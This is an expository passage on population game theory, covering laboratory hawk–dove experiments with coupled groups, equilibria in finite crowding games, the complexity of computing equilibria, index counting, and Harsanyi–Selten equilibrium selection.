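Both hawk–dove experiments below use identical groups and the original payoffs, so they test the symmetric game. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, compared the two extremes of matching. They ran eight sessions, seven with 12 students and one with 10. Each session had 20 two-minute periods. Students could switch between the actions, neutrally labelled A and B, at any moment, and a screen showed them their own payoff and their opponents' average behaviour.

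For ten periods, each student played against all the others. For the other ten, the computer split the students into two fixed halves, and each student played only against the other half. Each treatment came first in half of the sessions. Nobody told the students when the matching changed, and the payoffs and the display stayed the same, so they could not agree on a new way of playing. The computer also assigned each student a random action at the start of each period.

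Their estimates for the end of a period are:

| | One group: predicted | One group: observed | Two groups: predicted | Two groups: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawks among all players | 67% | 69% | 50% | 58% |
| Gap in hawk share between the halves | 21 points | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
| Earnings, as a share of the maximum | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |
| Inequality (Gini coefficient, 0 means equal) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

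The predicted gap of 21 points between the halves in the one-group treatment is due to chance alone. The halves are only labels in that treatment, and two random sets of six people, each a hawk with probability 2/3, differ by that much on average. Payoffs depend almost entirely on the aggregate, as they do at κ = 1/2, so there is no systematic tendency for the halves to become more alike or more different.

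With two groups, the same people separated into hawks and doves, and the gap between the groups was still growing when time ran out. On average, one person in the hawk group and one or two in the dove group were playing the other action. In the group-pure equilibrium, a hawk would lose 6 by switching, while a dove would lose only 3.

The groups did not move directly to separation either. The share of hawks began near one half, as the random start implies, and jumped to two thirds or more within seconds. Some increase is expected, since a hawk earns 1.5 more than a dove when half the opponents are hawks. But the jump was sharpest in the later two-group periods, when people had already been through several rounds of separation. Oprea and colleagues suspect that each group tries to force the other into the dove role, a "vendetta" that wears off as the period goes on.

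The previous period's outcome affected which half ended with more hawks. In 71 of the 72 periods that followed another two-group period, one half ended with more than two thirds hawks and the other with fewer. The halves ended on the same sides of two thirds as in the previous period in 17 of 19 cases when the random start already put them there, but in only 9 of 20 when the start reversed their sides.

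The two-thirds share of hawk play in the one-group treatment came from a mix of specialists and players who switched, not from everybody playing hawk two thirds of the time. An earlier version of *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2010) counts players as specialists if they spend at least 80% of a period on one action. Among those who mostly played hawk, half were specialists in the one-group treatment and about two thirds in the two-group treatment. Most of the players who mostly played dove kept switching. About half of all players specialised, so Nash's mass-action reading describes these groups only in part.

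Earlier experiments had found much less separation. Oprea and colleagues describe one by Friedman in which two groups made simultaneous choices over 10 to 16 rounds and came within one player of a pure equilibrium in only 14% of cases. The players may have had too little time or too little information. *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2021) shows that two groups can converge to an inefficient mixed state if people revise their actions after observing only a few past interactions. *Stable mixing in Hawk–Dove Games under best experienced payoff dynamics* (Arigapudi and Heller, 2025) finds stable mixing under a related rule. Oprea's students saw the average behaviour of all their opponents at every moment, rather than a small sample.

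### Six values of κ

Benndorf and colleagues tested the range between the extremes in six sessions in Düsseldorf, each with 24 students in two groups of 12. Each session used κ = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 in a different order, with 210 seconds for each value, and the computer reshuffled the groups for each one. The students saw one payoff table for their own group and one for the other, with the payoffs already multiplied by the two weights, and chose a single action that counted in both.

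A separation index measures success as the share of hawks in the more hawkish group minus the share in the other group, both over the last 60 seconds. The index cannot be much below zero, so chance alone makes it positive.

| κ | Predicted index | Observed index |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | 0 | 0 to 0.13 in all 18 runs |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.13 to 0.65, average 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.70 to 0.95 in five sessions, 0.45 in the other |
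| 1 | 1 | average 0.93 |

The index did not differ significantly among the three lowest values of κ. It then rose between κ = 0.4 and 0.6 and again between 0.6 and 0.8, with p = 0.031 each time. This is the smallest p-value the test can give with six sessions, and it means that every session moved in the predicted direction. So the groups behave similarly at low κ and diverge at high κ, but they diverge at a higher κ and less sharply than the replicator dynamic implies. At κ = 0.6, three sessions looked much like the runs at 0.4.

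Most of the incomplete separation comes from the dove groups. At κ = 1, the share of hawks in the hawk group exceeded 99% in five sessions and was 96% in the sixth, while in every session some members of the dove group kept playing hawk. Benndorf and colleagues read this as an attempt to push play towards the opposite equilibrium. In some sessions at κ = 0.8, the groups switched roles several times. At this κ, a dove who plays hawk in the group-pure equilibrium loses only 1.2, and if the whole group managed to reverse the roles, each member's payoff would rise from 4.2 to 12.

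### Can errors explain the departures?

In the three treatments where both groups should consist of two thirds hawks, hawks also averaged only 58%. Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez (2017), in *Perturbed Best Response Dynamics in a Hawk–Dove Game*, attribute both this shortfall and the weak separation to errors. They assume that a person who gains d from being a hawk chooses hawk with probability G(d/σ), where G is the logistic distribution function and σ measures the size of the errors. This is the same as the taste model in the section on conformity.

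Errors pull every group towards equal shares of hawks and doves, so the mixed share falls below 2/3. They also delay separation. Let m be the share of hawks when both groups behave alike, and let group 1 move up by a small ε and group 2 down by as much. The gain from being a hawk in group 1 rises by 9(2κ − 1)ε, and this attracts m(1 − m)/σ times as many people. The gap grows only if

9(2κ − 1)·m(1 − m)/σ > 1.

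The value of σ that best fits all the sessions is about 0.4, though the fitted value ranges from about 0.3 to 1.2 across sessions. A σ of 0.4 implies m ≈ 0.64 and a threshold of κ ≈ 0.60 instead of 0.5. The treatment at 0.6 was therefore almost on the threshold, where small differences between sessions matter a lot. This would explain why its results were so scattered.

The same value of σ accounts for only about a third of the shortfall in hawks, since it predicts 64% and the observed share was 58%. A σ of about 2.2 would predict 58%, but then the groups would not separate even at κ = 1, where they separated almost completely. Errors of a single size therefore cannot explain both findings, and something else must have discouraged students from playing hawk in the mixed treatments. Oprea and colleagues had considered two such motives beforehand, an aversion to the wider spread of a hawk's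 payoffs (0 or 15, against 3 or 9 for a dove) and a wish for the equal outcome in which both sides earn 9. But their own students, with the same payoffs, showed no excess of doves.

### Forty-eight coupled games

In the general model, people can play one game within their group and a different one against the other group. Martínez Martínez (2016), in *Three essays on equilibrium selection with coupled populations*, finds up to 21 ways the stable states of such a pair of games can change with κ, but only four once people make errors. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021), in *Games With Coupled Populations*, sort the games into ten regions with different sets of attractors and report continuous-time experiments on 48 variants. Play largely matched the theory, including in games beyond the hawk–dove case.

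They also found a pattern in the misses. Play settled further from the predicted state when the eigenvalues there were smaller in absolute value. These eigenvalues are the rates at which the replicator dynamic removes small disturbances, so a small one means a weak pull. We can calculate the weakest pull at the predicted state for each treatment of the 2016 experiment:

| κ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
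|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest pull | 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3 |

The pattern holds in the treatments where the groups should separate, with the index furthest from its predicted value at κ = 0.6 and closest at κ = 1. At κ = 0.4 the pull is as weak as at 0.6, yet the groups stayed within 0.13 of each other. The error model can explain the difference, because errors push both groups towards the same share, which hinders separation at 0.6 but helps keep the groups together at 0.4.

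## Carrying the result over to a finite number of players

In one of the hawk–dove experiments, each group had twelve students, so one student's switch changed the group's share of hawks by about eight percentage points, whereas in the continuum theory one person's switch has no effect on the share.

In a crowding game with N players of weight 1/N each, a player who switches to an action used by a share a_j of the population gets the payoff for a share of a_j + 1/N. Crowding therefore makes players less willing to switch than in the continuum, which can create additional equilibria, whereas conformity makes them more willing to switch.

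### Twenty drivers

In the driving game with J = −1, h = (0.42, 0.2) and ten players in each group, a driver from group 1 gets 0.42 − d/20 when d people drive, and is content to drive if d is at most 8.4. A member of group 1 who stays home would become driver number d + 1 by switching, and is content to stay home if d + 1 is at least 8.4. Members of group 2 drive only if d is at most 4.

If d were 9 or more, every driver would rather stay at home. If it were 7 or less, all ten members of group 1 would want to drive. So exactly eight people drive, all from group 1. The number of drivers is unique, but any eight of the ten members can be the ones who drive, so there are 45 equilibria.

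In the continuum, 84% of group 1 drives, and every member of the group is indifferent between driving and not driving. With twenty players, each of the eight drivers gets 0.02 and a ninth would get −0.03. All 45 equilibria are therefore strict, even though some members of group 1 drive and others don't.

Even the number of drivers need not be unique. With h = (0.4, 0.2), a member of group 1 is indifferent about becoming the eighth driver, so seven or eight people can drive in equilibrium. With h = (0.54, 0.52), exactly ten people drive in every equilibrium, but they can be any ten of the twenty. Drivers get 0.04 or 0.02, depending on their group, and an eleventh driver would get −0.01 or −0.03. This gives 184,756 equilibria and eleven states, from all of group 1 driving to all of group 2 driving. The continuum game has only one equilibrium state, in which all of group 1 and 4% of group 2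 drive.

The extra states can occur only if some member of group 1 is willing to stay home and some member of group 2 is willing to drive. The first requires a + 1/N ≥ h_1 and the second a ≤ h_2, so the trip value h_1 can exceed h_2 by at most 1/N. Here the difference is 0.02 and each player's weight, 1/N, is 0.05. If we double the number of players in each group, only one state remains, in which all twenty members of group 1 drive.

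### Equal and unequal weights

Milchtaich (1996), in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, proves that every finite crowding game has a pure-strategy equilibrium if all players have the same weight, even if their payoff functions differ. The proof adds players one at a time.

Suppose that N − 1 players are in equilibrium, and let the last player join a best action. If this makes one of its users want to leave, let that player move to their best alternative, and so on. At each stage, the only change from the old equilibrium is one extra user on one action. Each mover picks an action that is best even with the extra user on it and every other action at its old level. Later moves can only make that action less crowded and the others more crowded, so nobody moves twice. The chain therefore ends after at most N moves, when nobody wants to move. Adding all the players one at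 a time in this way takes at most N(N + 1)/2 moves.

If people instead start from an arbitrary assignment and take turns switching to best actions, they can cycle without ever reaching an equilibrium, even with three players and three actions. But Milchtaich shows that from every starting point, some sequence of such switches leads to an equilibrium, so people reach one with probability 1 if the order of movers is random enough.

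Unequal weights can destroy existence. In Milchtaich's example, three players with weights 1, 2 and 3 choose among actions A, B and C. Action C pays everybody 1 divided by the total weight on it. Only players 1 and 2 have any use for B, and only player 3 has any use for A. Each player turns out to avoid one particular other player:

| | Weight | If the avoided player is on C | If the avoided player is elsewhere |
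|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 avoids player 3 | 1 | C pays at most 0.25, B at least 0.27 | C pays at least 0.33, B at most 0.32 |
| Player 2 avoids player 1 | 2 | C pays at most 0.33, B pays 0.35 | C pays at least 0.20, B pays 0.18 |
| Player 3 avoids player 2 | 3 | C pays at most 0.20, A pays 0.22 | C pays at least 0.25, A pays 0.22 |

If player 1 is on C, player 2's best response is to stay off it, player 3's is then to be on it, and player 1 does better by leaving. If player 1 is not on C, player 2's best response is to be on it, player 3's is then to stay off it, and player 1 does better by joining. So no combination of choices is an equilibrium.

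Every feature of the example is needed to rule out a pure equilibrium. Even with unequal weights, one exists if there are only two players or two actions, or if all players have the same payoff functions. In many applications, a player's payoff separates into a private value for the action and an effect of congestion. *Weighted Congestion Games With Separable Preferences* (Milchtaich, 2009) shows that whether this guarantees existence depends on the exact form of the preferences.

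### Replacing each player by smaller copies

To study whether the different equilibria of a crowding game converge to one another as the game grows, Milchtaich replaces each player with r copies that have the same payoff functions and 1/r of the weight. In equilibrium, a player choosing action i must get at least the payoff that action j would give with one more copy on it. The weight of that copy goes to zero as r grows, and payoffs are continuous, so any limit of the finite games' equilibria is an equilibrium of the continuum game. If the continuum game has only one equilibrium state, as it generically does, all the equilibria of the finite games converge to it.

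In the game with h = (0.42, 0.2), three copies of each player give 25 drivers out of the 30 members of group 1, and 33 copies give 277 out of 330. The share approaches the continuum value of 84%. The number of ways to choose which members drive also grows, and is already 142,506 with three copies, so only the state converges.

The exceptions are games like the one with h = (0.5, 0.5), which has many equilibrium states both in the continuum and in the finite game, no matter how many copies replace each player. Milchtaich conjectures that most crowding games with many players have a small set of equilibria, whether or not they are copies of a smaller game.

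In *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (2020), Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues prove a similar result for players with unequal weights. It concerns mixed equilibria, since pure ones may not exist. Players choose routes that can share roads, and each road delays all its users equally. As the number of players grows and all weights shrink to zero, the random traffic in any sequence of equilibria converges to the fixed traffic of a continuum equilibrium.

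The simplest case has two identical roads. In equilibrium, every player may toss a coin to choose a road, half may take each road for certain, or some may commit to a road while the rest randomise. As the number of players grows, all these equilibria approach an even split between the roads.

Cominetti and colleagues also let players keep their full weight but appear on the road only with a small probability. The traffic on each road then stays random in the limit, with a Poisson distribution, and only its average matches a continuum equilibrium. This model may describe real roads better, since the number of cars varies from day to day.

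### Rounding a continuum equilibrium

Without crowding, an exact pure equilibrium may not exist, however many players there are. Let N be even, and let s be the share of the *other* players who choose A. Half the players are conformists, who gain s − 1/2 by choosing A instead of B. The other half are contrarians, who gain 1/2 − s. With N = 2 this is matching pennies.

If more than half of all players were on A, every conformist would want A and every contrarian B, which would put exactly half on A. The same contradiction arises if fewer than half are on A. If exactly half are on A, a conformist on A sees slightly less than half of the others on A and wants to switch. A conformist on B sees slightly more than half of the others on A and also wants to switch. So there is no pure equilibrium.

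But at the even division, switching would raise a conformist's payoff by only 1/(2(N − 1)), which is 0.5 with two players, 0.056 with ten and 0.005 with a hundred. Contrarians would lose by switching.

We can find such a near-equilibrium in any population game whose payoffs do not depend too strongly on any one player. We start from an equilibrium state x of the continuum game, with K groups and n actions, and divide the N players among the groups in the same proportions as in that game.

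1. In group k, the ideal number of people on action i is N·x_ki, which may not be whole. Round some of these numbers up and others down, using only actions that the group uses in x, so that the group's total stays right. This shifts at most n/2 people per group, or Kn/2 in all.
2. Let δ be the most by which one person's move can change anybody's payoff from a given action. After the rounding, every payoff is within δKn/2 of its value at x, where everybody was playing a best action.
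3. A person who now switches changes the state once more, which adds at most δ.

Therefore, no player can gain more than δ(Kn + 1). If payoffs depend smoothly on shares of the population, δ is proportional to 1/N, so doubling the number of players halves the bound.

This bound is useless if everybody has a different payoff function, because K is then as large as N. *Lipschitz Games* (Azrieli and Shmaya, 2011) proves a bound of 2nδ that does not depend on the number of payoff functions, provided that each person's payoff depends only on their own action and on how many others choose each action. The proof extends the payoffs to fractional head counts and lets each player split between actions, which guarantees an equilibrium. By the Shapley–Folkman theorem, a finite counterpart of Lyapunov's theorem, the same head counts can be reached with all but n − 1 players choosing a single best action.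 The remaining players can each pick any of their best actions, which changes every payoff by at most nδ and the difference between any two payoffs by at most 2nδ.

The bound is weak if payoffs are steep. Suppose that conformists get 1 for choosing what most of the others choose and 0 otherwise, and contrarians get the reverse. Then δ = 1, and in every pure profile somebody could gain 1 by switching, even with a million players.

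If payoffs depend on which individuals do what, one player's choice must have less effect on the others' payoffs to guarantee a near-equilibrium. Azrieli and Shmaya show that near-equilibria exist if this effect, δ, shrinks faster than 1/√(N log N), but they also construct games with δ of order 1/√N in which somebody can always gain more than 1/3 by switching. To prove existence, they let everybody randomise according to a mixed equilibrium and show that the resulting choices are probably close to an equilibrium.

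That method can fail where rounding works. In their example, a town has one restaurant, where guests get a payoff of 1 if about half the town comes and 0 if the number is well away from half, with a gradual change in between. People who stay at home get about 1/2. Everybody tossing a coin is an equilibrium, because both choices give the same payoff on average. But on a typical evening the guests get either 1 or 0, so some people regret their choice. Rounding instead leads to an empty restaurant or to a number of guests at which each gets about 1/2.

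### How hard equilibria are to compute

Brandt, Fischer and Holzer (2008), in *Symmetries and the Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibrium*, study games in which payoffs depend on how many players choose each action, not on which players do. They show that a computer can quickly decide whether an exact pure equilibrium exists if the number of actions is fixed. If the number of actions grows with the number of players, the problem is NP-hard, so probably no fast method exists.

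If twenty people each choose whether to drive or stay home, there are 1,048,576 possible assignments but only 21 possible numbers of drivers. For each number, we can list who would be content to drive and who would be content to stay home, then check whether exactly that many people can drive with everyone content. With eight drivers, members of group 1 are content with either choice and members of group 2 are content only at home, so everyone is content if eight members of group 1 drive and the rest stay home.

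A near-equilibrium in pure strategies is also easy to find if δ is small. In *Computing Equilibria in Anonymous Games*, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2007) gave a method whose running time is proportional to the size of the payoff tables. Their error bound grew with the square of the number of actions, and they conjectured the linear dependence that Azrieli and Shmaya later proved. It matters here too that payoffs depend only on head counts, since *PPAD-Complete Pure Approximate Nash Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* (2022) shows that the problem is hard for games with small individual influence in general.

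If payoffs are steep, we may have to settle for a mixed equilibrium, which always exists. For two actions, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou round each player's probability to a nearby multiple of 1/k. They prove that some such rounding changes the distribution of the head count by at most about 1/√k, however many players there are. Searching through the rounded strategies then takes polynomial time for any fixed accuracy. Always choosing the nearest multiple can fail. If each of N people drives with probability 1/N, it gives 0 and an empty road, although somebody drives about 63% of the time.

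Later work showed how the difficulty of computing an equilibrium depends on the permitted error. Chen, Durfee and Orfanou proved in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2014) that finding a mixed equilibrium is PPAD-complete with seven actions if the permitted error is exponentially small in the number of players N. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. Cheng, Diakonikolas and Stewart noted in *Playing Anonymous Games using Simple Strategies* (2016) that five actions are enough for this result, and gave a polynomial-time method for errors slightly larger than 1/N, such as N to the power −0.99.

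Liu (2026), in *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation*, shows that computing an equilibrium to within an exponentially small error is hard even with two actions. With three actions, reaching an error of 1/N takes more than polynomial time if, as researchers conjecture, the hardest problems in PPAD take exponential time. Liu's payoff tables allow one player's move to change a payoff sharply, so these results do not conflict with the easy rounding that is possible when payoffs change gradually. They also do not affect crowding games with equal weights, where adding players one at a time finds an exact pure equilibrium.

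### Groups whose members differ slightly

People in real groups are rarely identical. Suppose that trip values in the driving game vary between 0 and 1, and a modeller sorts people into K groups of equal width, each represented by its average value. Each person's trip value is then within 1/K of their group's average, so someone who makes the choice that is best for that average loses at most 1/K, apart from the effect of their own car. Using more groups reduces this error but leaves fewer people in each.

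Cont and Hu (2025), in *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*, analyse this trade-off for games that last several periods. They replace N differing players with K groups of identical ones, solve the continuum game for those groups, and give each real player their group's strategy, which may be mixed. The error, which bounds players' average gain from deviating, has one part due to the finite size of the groups and another due to differences within them. Because the bound is on the average, a few players could gain much more.

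One of their examples has two types of firm with different costs of ordering raw materials. Treating all firms as one group leaves an error that is proportional to the cost difference and does not shrink as the number of firms grows. Using two groups removes that error but makes the finite-size error up to 1.41 times as large. Two groups give the better guarantee once the number of firms passes a threshold, which quadruples if the cost difference halves.

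With very many players, the error from differences within groups dominates, and the best grouping for a given K minimises the variance within groups. If the players' characteristics are spread evenly over an interval, this error falls like 1/K and the finite-size error grows like √(K/N), so the best number of groups grows like the cube root of N.

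## Deciding whether the remaining equilibria call for a selection theory

Adding players does not reduce the number of strict equilibria. If a continuum game has two strict equilibria, so does every large enough finite version. We may then want an equilibrium selection theory, a rule that picks one equilibrium in every game. Such theories rest on strong assumptions, and many games with several equilibria do not need one. We can take the steps below in order and stop as soon as one gives an answer.

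1. Compare the outcomes. If all the equilibria have the same aggregate and give every group the same payoff, it rarely matters which one occurs. In the driving game with h = (0.5, 0.5), half the population drives and everybody gets 0 in every equilibrium. In the hawk–dove contest at κ = 0.8, both group-pure equilibria have 50% hawks, but one group earns 12 and the other 4.2. Here we can stop if we only want to know how many hawks there are, but not if we want to know which group they come from.
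2. Look for ties. In the earlier game with two parallel roads, a group of mass 0.8 did not mind traffic, and its arbitrary choices determined the payoff of the other group. If its members prefer the northern road by 0.01, they all take it. If they dislike traffic very slightly instead, traffic divides evenly. Either change leaves only one possible level of traffic on each road, so we need a better measurement of the group's preferences and not a selection theory.
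3. Drop the equilibria that people would drift away from after a small disturbance, and see whether only one is left.
4. Ask whether history or an institution has already picked an equilibrium.
5. If two or more strict equilibria with different aggregates are still left, we need a selection theory.

Strict equilibria survive the second and third steps because anyone who deviates alone loses, even after a small change in payoffs or behaviour. State-robustness does not rank them either, and Sun and Guo suggest ranking them by history, institutions, welfare or risk dominance.

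### Counting equilibria with the index

Before comparing equilibria, we need to know we have found them all. In Volpe's uniqueness proof, every equilibrium has index +1 or −1, and the indices sum to 1. This also holds when the members of a group are identical.

With two actions, we take the groups that split at the equilibrium, write down the matrix of their effects on one another's gain from A, and reverse the sign of every entry. The index is the sign of the determinant, or +1 if no group splits. The method requires a regular game, in which every action a group does not use is strictly worse for it and none of these determinants is zero. Almost all games are regular.

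With one group, the sum is easy to check. If "all A" and "all B" are both strict equilibria, the gain from playing A is negative when nobody plays A and positive when everybody does, so it crosses zero upwards one more time than downwards. Each upward crossing counts −1, while each downward crossing and each end point counts +1, so the total is 1.

For finite games, van Damme (2002) derives the sum from the Poincaré–Hopf theorem in *Strategic Equilibrium*. *Generalized Poincaré-Hopf Theorem for Compact Nonsmooth Regions* extends that theorem to regions with edges and corners, such as the set of states of a population game.

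The messaging app with h = (−0.3, −0.6) has these indices:

| Share on the app | Group that splits | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | +1 |
| 0.3 | group 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | none | +1 |
| 0.6 | group 2 | −1 |
| 1 | none | +1 |

Since the indices add up to 1, the number of equilibria is odd. A game with three strict equilibria has at least two others with index −1, so if we found the three group-pure equilibria by trying every assignment, we would know the list was incomplete. Likewise, if we find one equilibrium with index −1, there must be at least two more.

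The count also proves uniqueness in some games where monotonicity fails. Suppose group 1's gain from driving is h_1 − a − 0.1x_1 and group 2's is h_2 − a² − 0.1x_2, where x_1 and x_2 are the masses of drivers in the two groups and a is their sum. With the signs reversed, the effects are

[[1.1, 1], [2a, 2a + 0.1]].

The diagonal entries and the determinant, 0.11 + 0.2a, are all positive. Every equilibrium therefore has index +1, whichever groups split, and the equilibrium is unique barring ties. No fixed weights make this game monotone, because the weight on group 1 relative to group 2 would have to be below 0.88 when a = 0.1 and above 0.92 when a = 1.

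In large games, the difficulty is finding the equilibria in the first place. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (2026) shows that even finding one with index +1 is hard in two-player games with many actions.

### When only one equilibrium is stable

Demichelis and Ritzberger show in *From evolutionary to strategic stability* that an isolated equilibrium can be stable under some dynamic from a broad class only if its index is +1. The tipping points at 0.3 and 0.6 fail this condition. But a regular game with several equilibria always has at least two with index +1, so this condition alone cannot select one of them.

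Under conformity, the stability test never narrows several equilibria down to exactly one either. In the model with personal tastes, Volpe proves that there is almost always exactly one more stable equilibrium than unstable ones, provided no group is repelled by its own behaviour, directly or through other groups. If there are several equilibria, at least two of them are then always stable.

A single stable equilibrium can remain in two ways. One is a tie. Suppose joining an app gives a payoff of a, the share of people who join, and staying off gives 0. Then a = 0 and a = 1 are both equilibria, but at a = 0 everybody wants to join once a few people do. This equilibrium has index 0, and adding 0.01 to the payoff from joining removes it. Subtracting 0.01 would make it strict, so we have to be sure about the payoffs near a = 0.

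The other way is an equilibrium with index +1 that is unstable because play cycles around it. Take rock–paper–scissors with payoffs of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie, and let people opt out for a payoff of 0.1. Anybody who plays and meets someone who has opted out gets 0. There are three equilibria: everybody opts out, nobody opts out and the other three actions have equal shares, or 40% opt out and the rest divide equally. In the last one, rock, paper and scissors each pay 0.2 × (1 − 1 + 0.5) = 0.1, the same as opting out. Under the replicator dynamic, only the equilibrium in which everybody opts out is stable. But if fewer than 40% opt out at the start, those who play earn more than 0.1 on average, so opting out dies away. The population then cycles among rock, paper and scissors forever, unless their shares are exactly equal. The stable equilibrium is therefore a good prediction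 only if people start close enough to reach it.

### History and institutions

A strict equilibrium that people already play needs no further explanation. For example, when h = (−0.3, −0.6), the natural forecast for an app with no users is a = 0, although everybody would be better off at a = 1. If all of group 1 already uses the app, the forecast is a = 0.5.

Away from an equilibrium, we need to know how many members of each group are on the app, not only the total. Suppose the share of the population on the app is 0.55, with a mass of 0.1 from group 1 and 0.45 from group 2. At this share, members of group 1 want to join and members of group 2 want to leave. If both groups reconsider at the same rate, the share falls to 0.5, with only group 1 on the app. If group 1 reconsiders twice as fast as group 2, the share rises past 0.6 before enough of group 2 has left to prevent it, and then everybody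 joins.

An institution can also choose the equilibrium. A subsidy of 0.31 for members of group 1 makes them join the app regardless of what others do. A subsidy of 0.11 is then enough for group 2. Once everybody has joined, both subsidies can end and nobody will leave. Sometimes an announcement is enough, as when a government decides which side of the road people drive on. People do best to follow the announcement if they expect others to follow it.

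In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, Harsanyi and Selten (1988) seek a theory that selects exactly one equilibrium in every game and depends only on the game's mathematical structure, so they deliberately exclude information about its context. Their theory is therefore useful for a game with no history, but it gives us no reason to prefer its answer to a known convention.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

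One of the two ways Harsanyi and Selten compare equilibria is payoff dominance. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if everybody earns more in it. In the messaging app with h = (−0.3, −0.6), both groups earn most in "all A", so it payoff-dominates the other equilibria.

Risk dominance asks which equilibrium is safer when people are unsure what others will do. The usual example is the stag hunt, here with van Damme's payoffs:

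| | Other hunts the stag | Other hunts hares |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt the stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Hunt hares** | 3 | 2 |

The equilibrium in which both players hunt the stag is payoff-dominant, but a player who deviates from it loses only 1, compared with 2 for deviating from the hare equilibrium. Hunting the stag is therefore worthwhile only for a player who is at least two-thirds sure that the other will do the same. The hare equilibrium is risk-dominant because, in games with two players and two actions, the equilibrium with the larger product of the players' deviation losses risk-dominates the other.

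When the two criteria conflict, Harsanyi and Selten give priority to payoff dominance. Van Damme finds their arguments for this unconvincing, and Harsanyi published a revised theory in 1995 that relies on risk dominance instead. Robert Aumann argued that talking beforehand need not lead players to agree on the stag, because a hare hunter also earns more, 3 instead of 2, if the other hunts the stag. Each player would therefore urge the other to hunt the stag, whatever they planned to do themselves, and a promise to do so would carry no information.

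In larger games, Harsanyi and Selten define risk dominance by a procedure:

1. Everybody knows that the outcome will be one of two equilibria, say "all A" or "all B", but not which. Each person gives "all A" some probability z and finds the best action for that z.
2. An observer who does not know these probabilities treats all values of z between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and so forecasts how likely each person is to choose A.
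3. People respond to the forecast. The forecast then gradually gives way to other people's actual choices: at stage t, a payoff is 1 − t times its value under the forecast plus t times its value under actual play. Harsanyi and Selten follow the equilibrium as t rises from 0 to 1, which they call the tracing procedure.

If the path ends at "all A" or "all B", that equilibrium risk-dominates the other. If it ends at a third equilibrium, neither dominates. Van Damme also notes that the relation can be circular in larger games, with each of three equilibria dominating the next.

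For many identical people, the procedure reduces to one condition. Suppose a safe action pays x and a risky action pays p(s) when a share s of the population takes it, where p rises from 0 to 1. A person takes the risky action if they think the probability that everyone else will take it is above x, so the forecast share is 1 − x. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) show in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* that the risky equilibrium is risk-dominant if p(1 − x) exceeds x. With p(s) = s², this holds when x is below about 0.38.

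Other ways of measuring risk agree with this one when there are two players but give different thresholds here. Werner Güth's rule compares only the losses from leaving each equilibrium and always puts the threshold at 0.5. A rule by Güth and Brigitte Kalkofen uses the best response when everybody else tosses a fair coin, which gives a threshold of p(1/2) = 0.25. At x = 0.3, the original measure and Güth's rule favour the risky equilibrium, while the coin-toss rule favours the safe one.

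### Groups that disagree

Now let A pay α_k + a to group k and B pay 1 − a to everybody, with α = (0.3, −0.3) and two groups of mass 1/2. Both actions are better in larger company, but apart from that group 1 prefers A and group 2 prefers B. Group k's gain from choosing A is α_k + 2a − 1, so group 1 wants A when a is above 0.35 and group 2 when a is above 0.65. Three equilibria are strict:

| | Share on A | Payoff, group 1 | Payoff, group 2 |
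|---|---|---|---|
| All A | 1 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| All B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Each group its own | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

There are also two tipping points, at 0.35 and 0.65, so the indices add up to 1.

Group 1 prefers "all A" and group 2 prefers "all B", so payoff dominance does not select between them. It counts against "each group its own", which both groups rank last. Volpe shows that such conflict is common. When two groups that influence each other positively lean strongly enough towards different actions, they do best in different equilibria. The same happens when two groups lean towards the same action but influence each other negatively.

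*Competing conventions* (Neary, 2012) studies a similar game, in which everybody interacts with everybody else, and finds that "each group its own" is an equilibrium if the smaller group's preference is strong enough. In our example, a smaller group of mass m needs a preference of at least 1 − 2m for this. A group with 30% of the population needs 0.4, so with a preference of 0.3 it would give in to the majority.

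Risk dominance does not select between "all A" and "all B" either. Members of group 1 choose A if z is above 0.35, and members of group 2 if it is above 0.65. So the forecast is that 65% of group 1 and 35% of group 2 choose A, which is half the population. Against that forecast, group 1 prefers A and group 2 prefers B. These choices already form the equilibrium "each group its own", and the path stays there until t = 1.

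Both "all A" and "all B" nevertheless risk-dominate "each group its own". In the comparison with "all A", the only question is whether group 2 will join group 1 on A. Group 2's gain from A is y − 0.3, where y is the proportion of group 2 on A. Its members choose A if they assign a probability above 0.3 to the others doing so, which gives a forecast of 70% on A and a gain of 0.4. The same calculation applies to "all B".

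But the full theory selects "each group its own". If several candidates remain and none dominates another, Harsanyi and Selten start the tracing procedure from the midpoint between them. Here that is half of each group on A, which again leads group 1 to A and group 2 to B. Any theory that picks one equilibrium and treats equivalent games alike must make the same choice. If we swap the groups and the actions, and add a constant to each group's payoffs, we get the same game. This swap turns "all A" into "all B" and exchanges the tipping points, so only "each group its own" stays the same. Yet both groups would prefer either common action. People could do better with a convention or by taking turns, but the theory excludes these options.

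Even if one group's preference is stronger than the other's, that does not necessarily help select an equilibrium. With α_1 at 0.3, "all A" risk-dominates "all B" only when group 2's preference for B is weaker than 0.1.

The app game with h = (−0.3, −0.6) has the same problem, although payoff dominance hides it. When "all A" is compared with "nobody joins", the forecast is that 55% join. Group 1 then joins and group 2 does not, so neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other. Risk dominance alone, with the same rule for ties, would select the equilibrium in which only group 1 joins.

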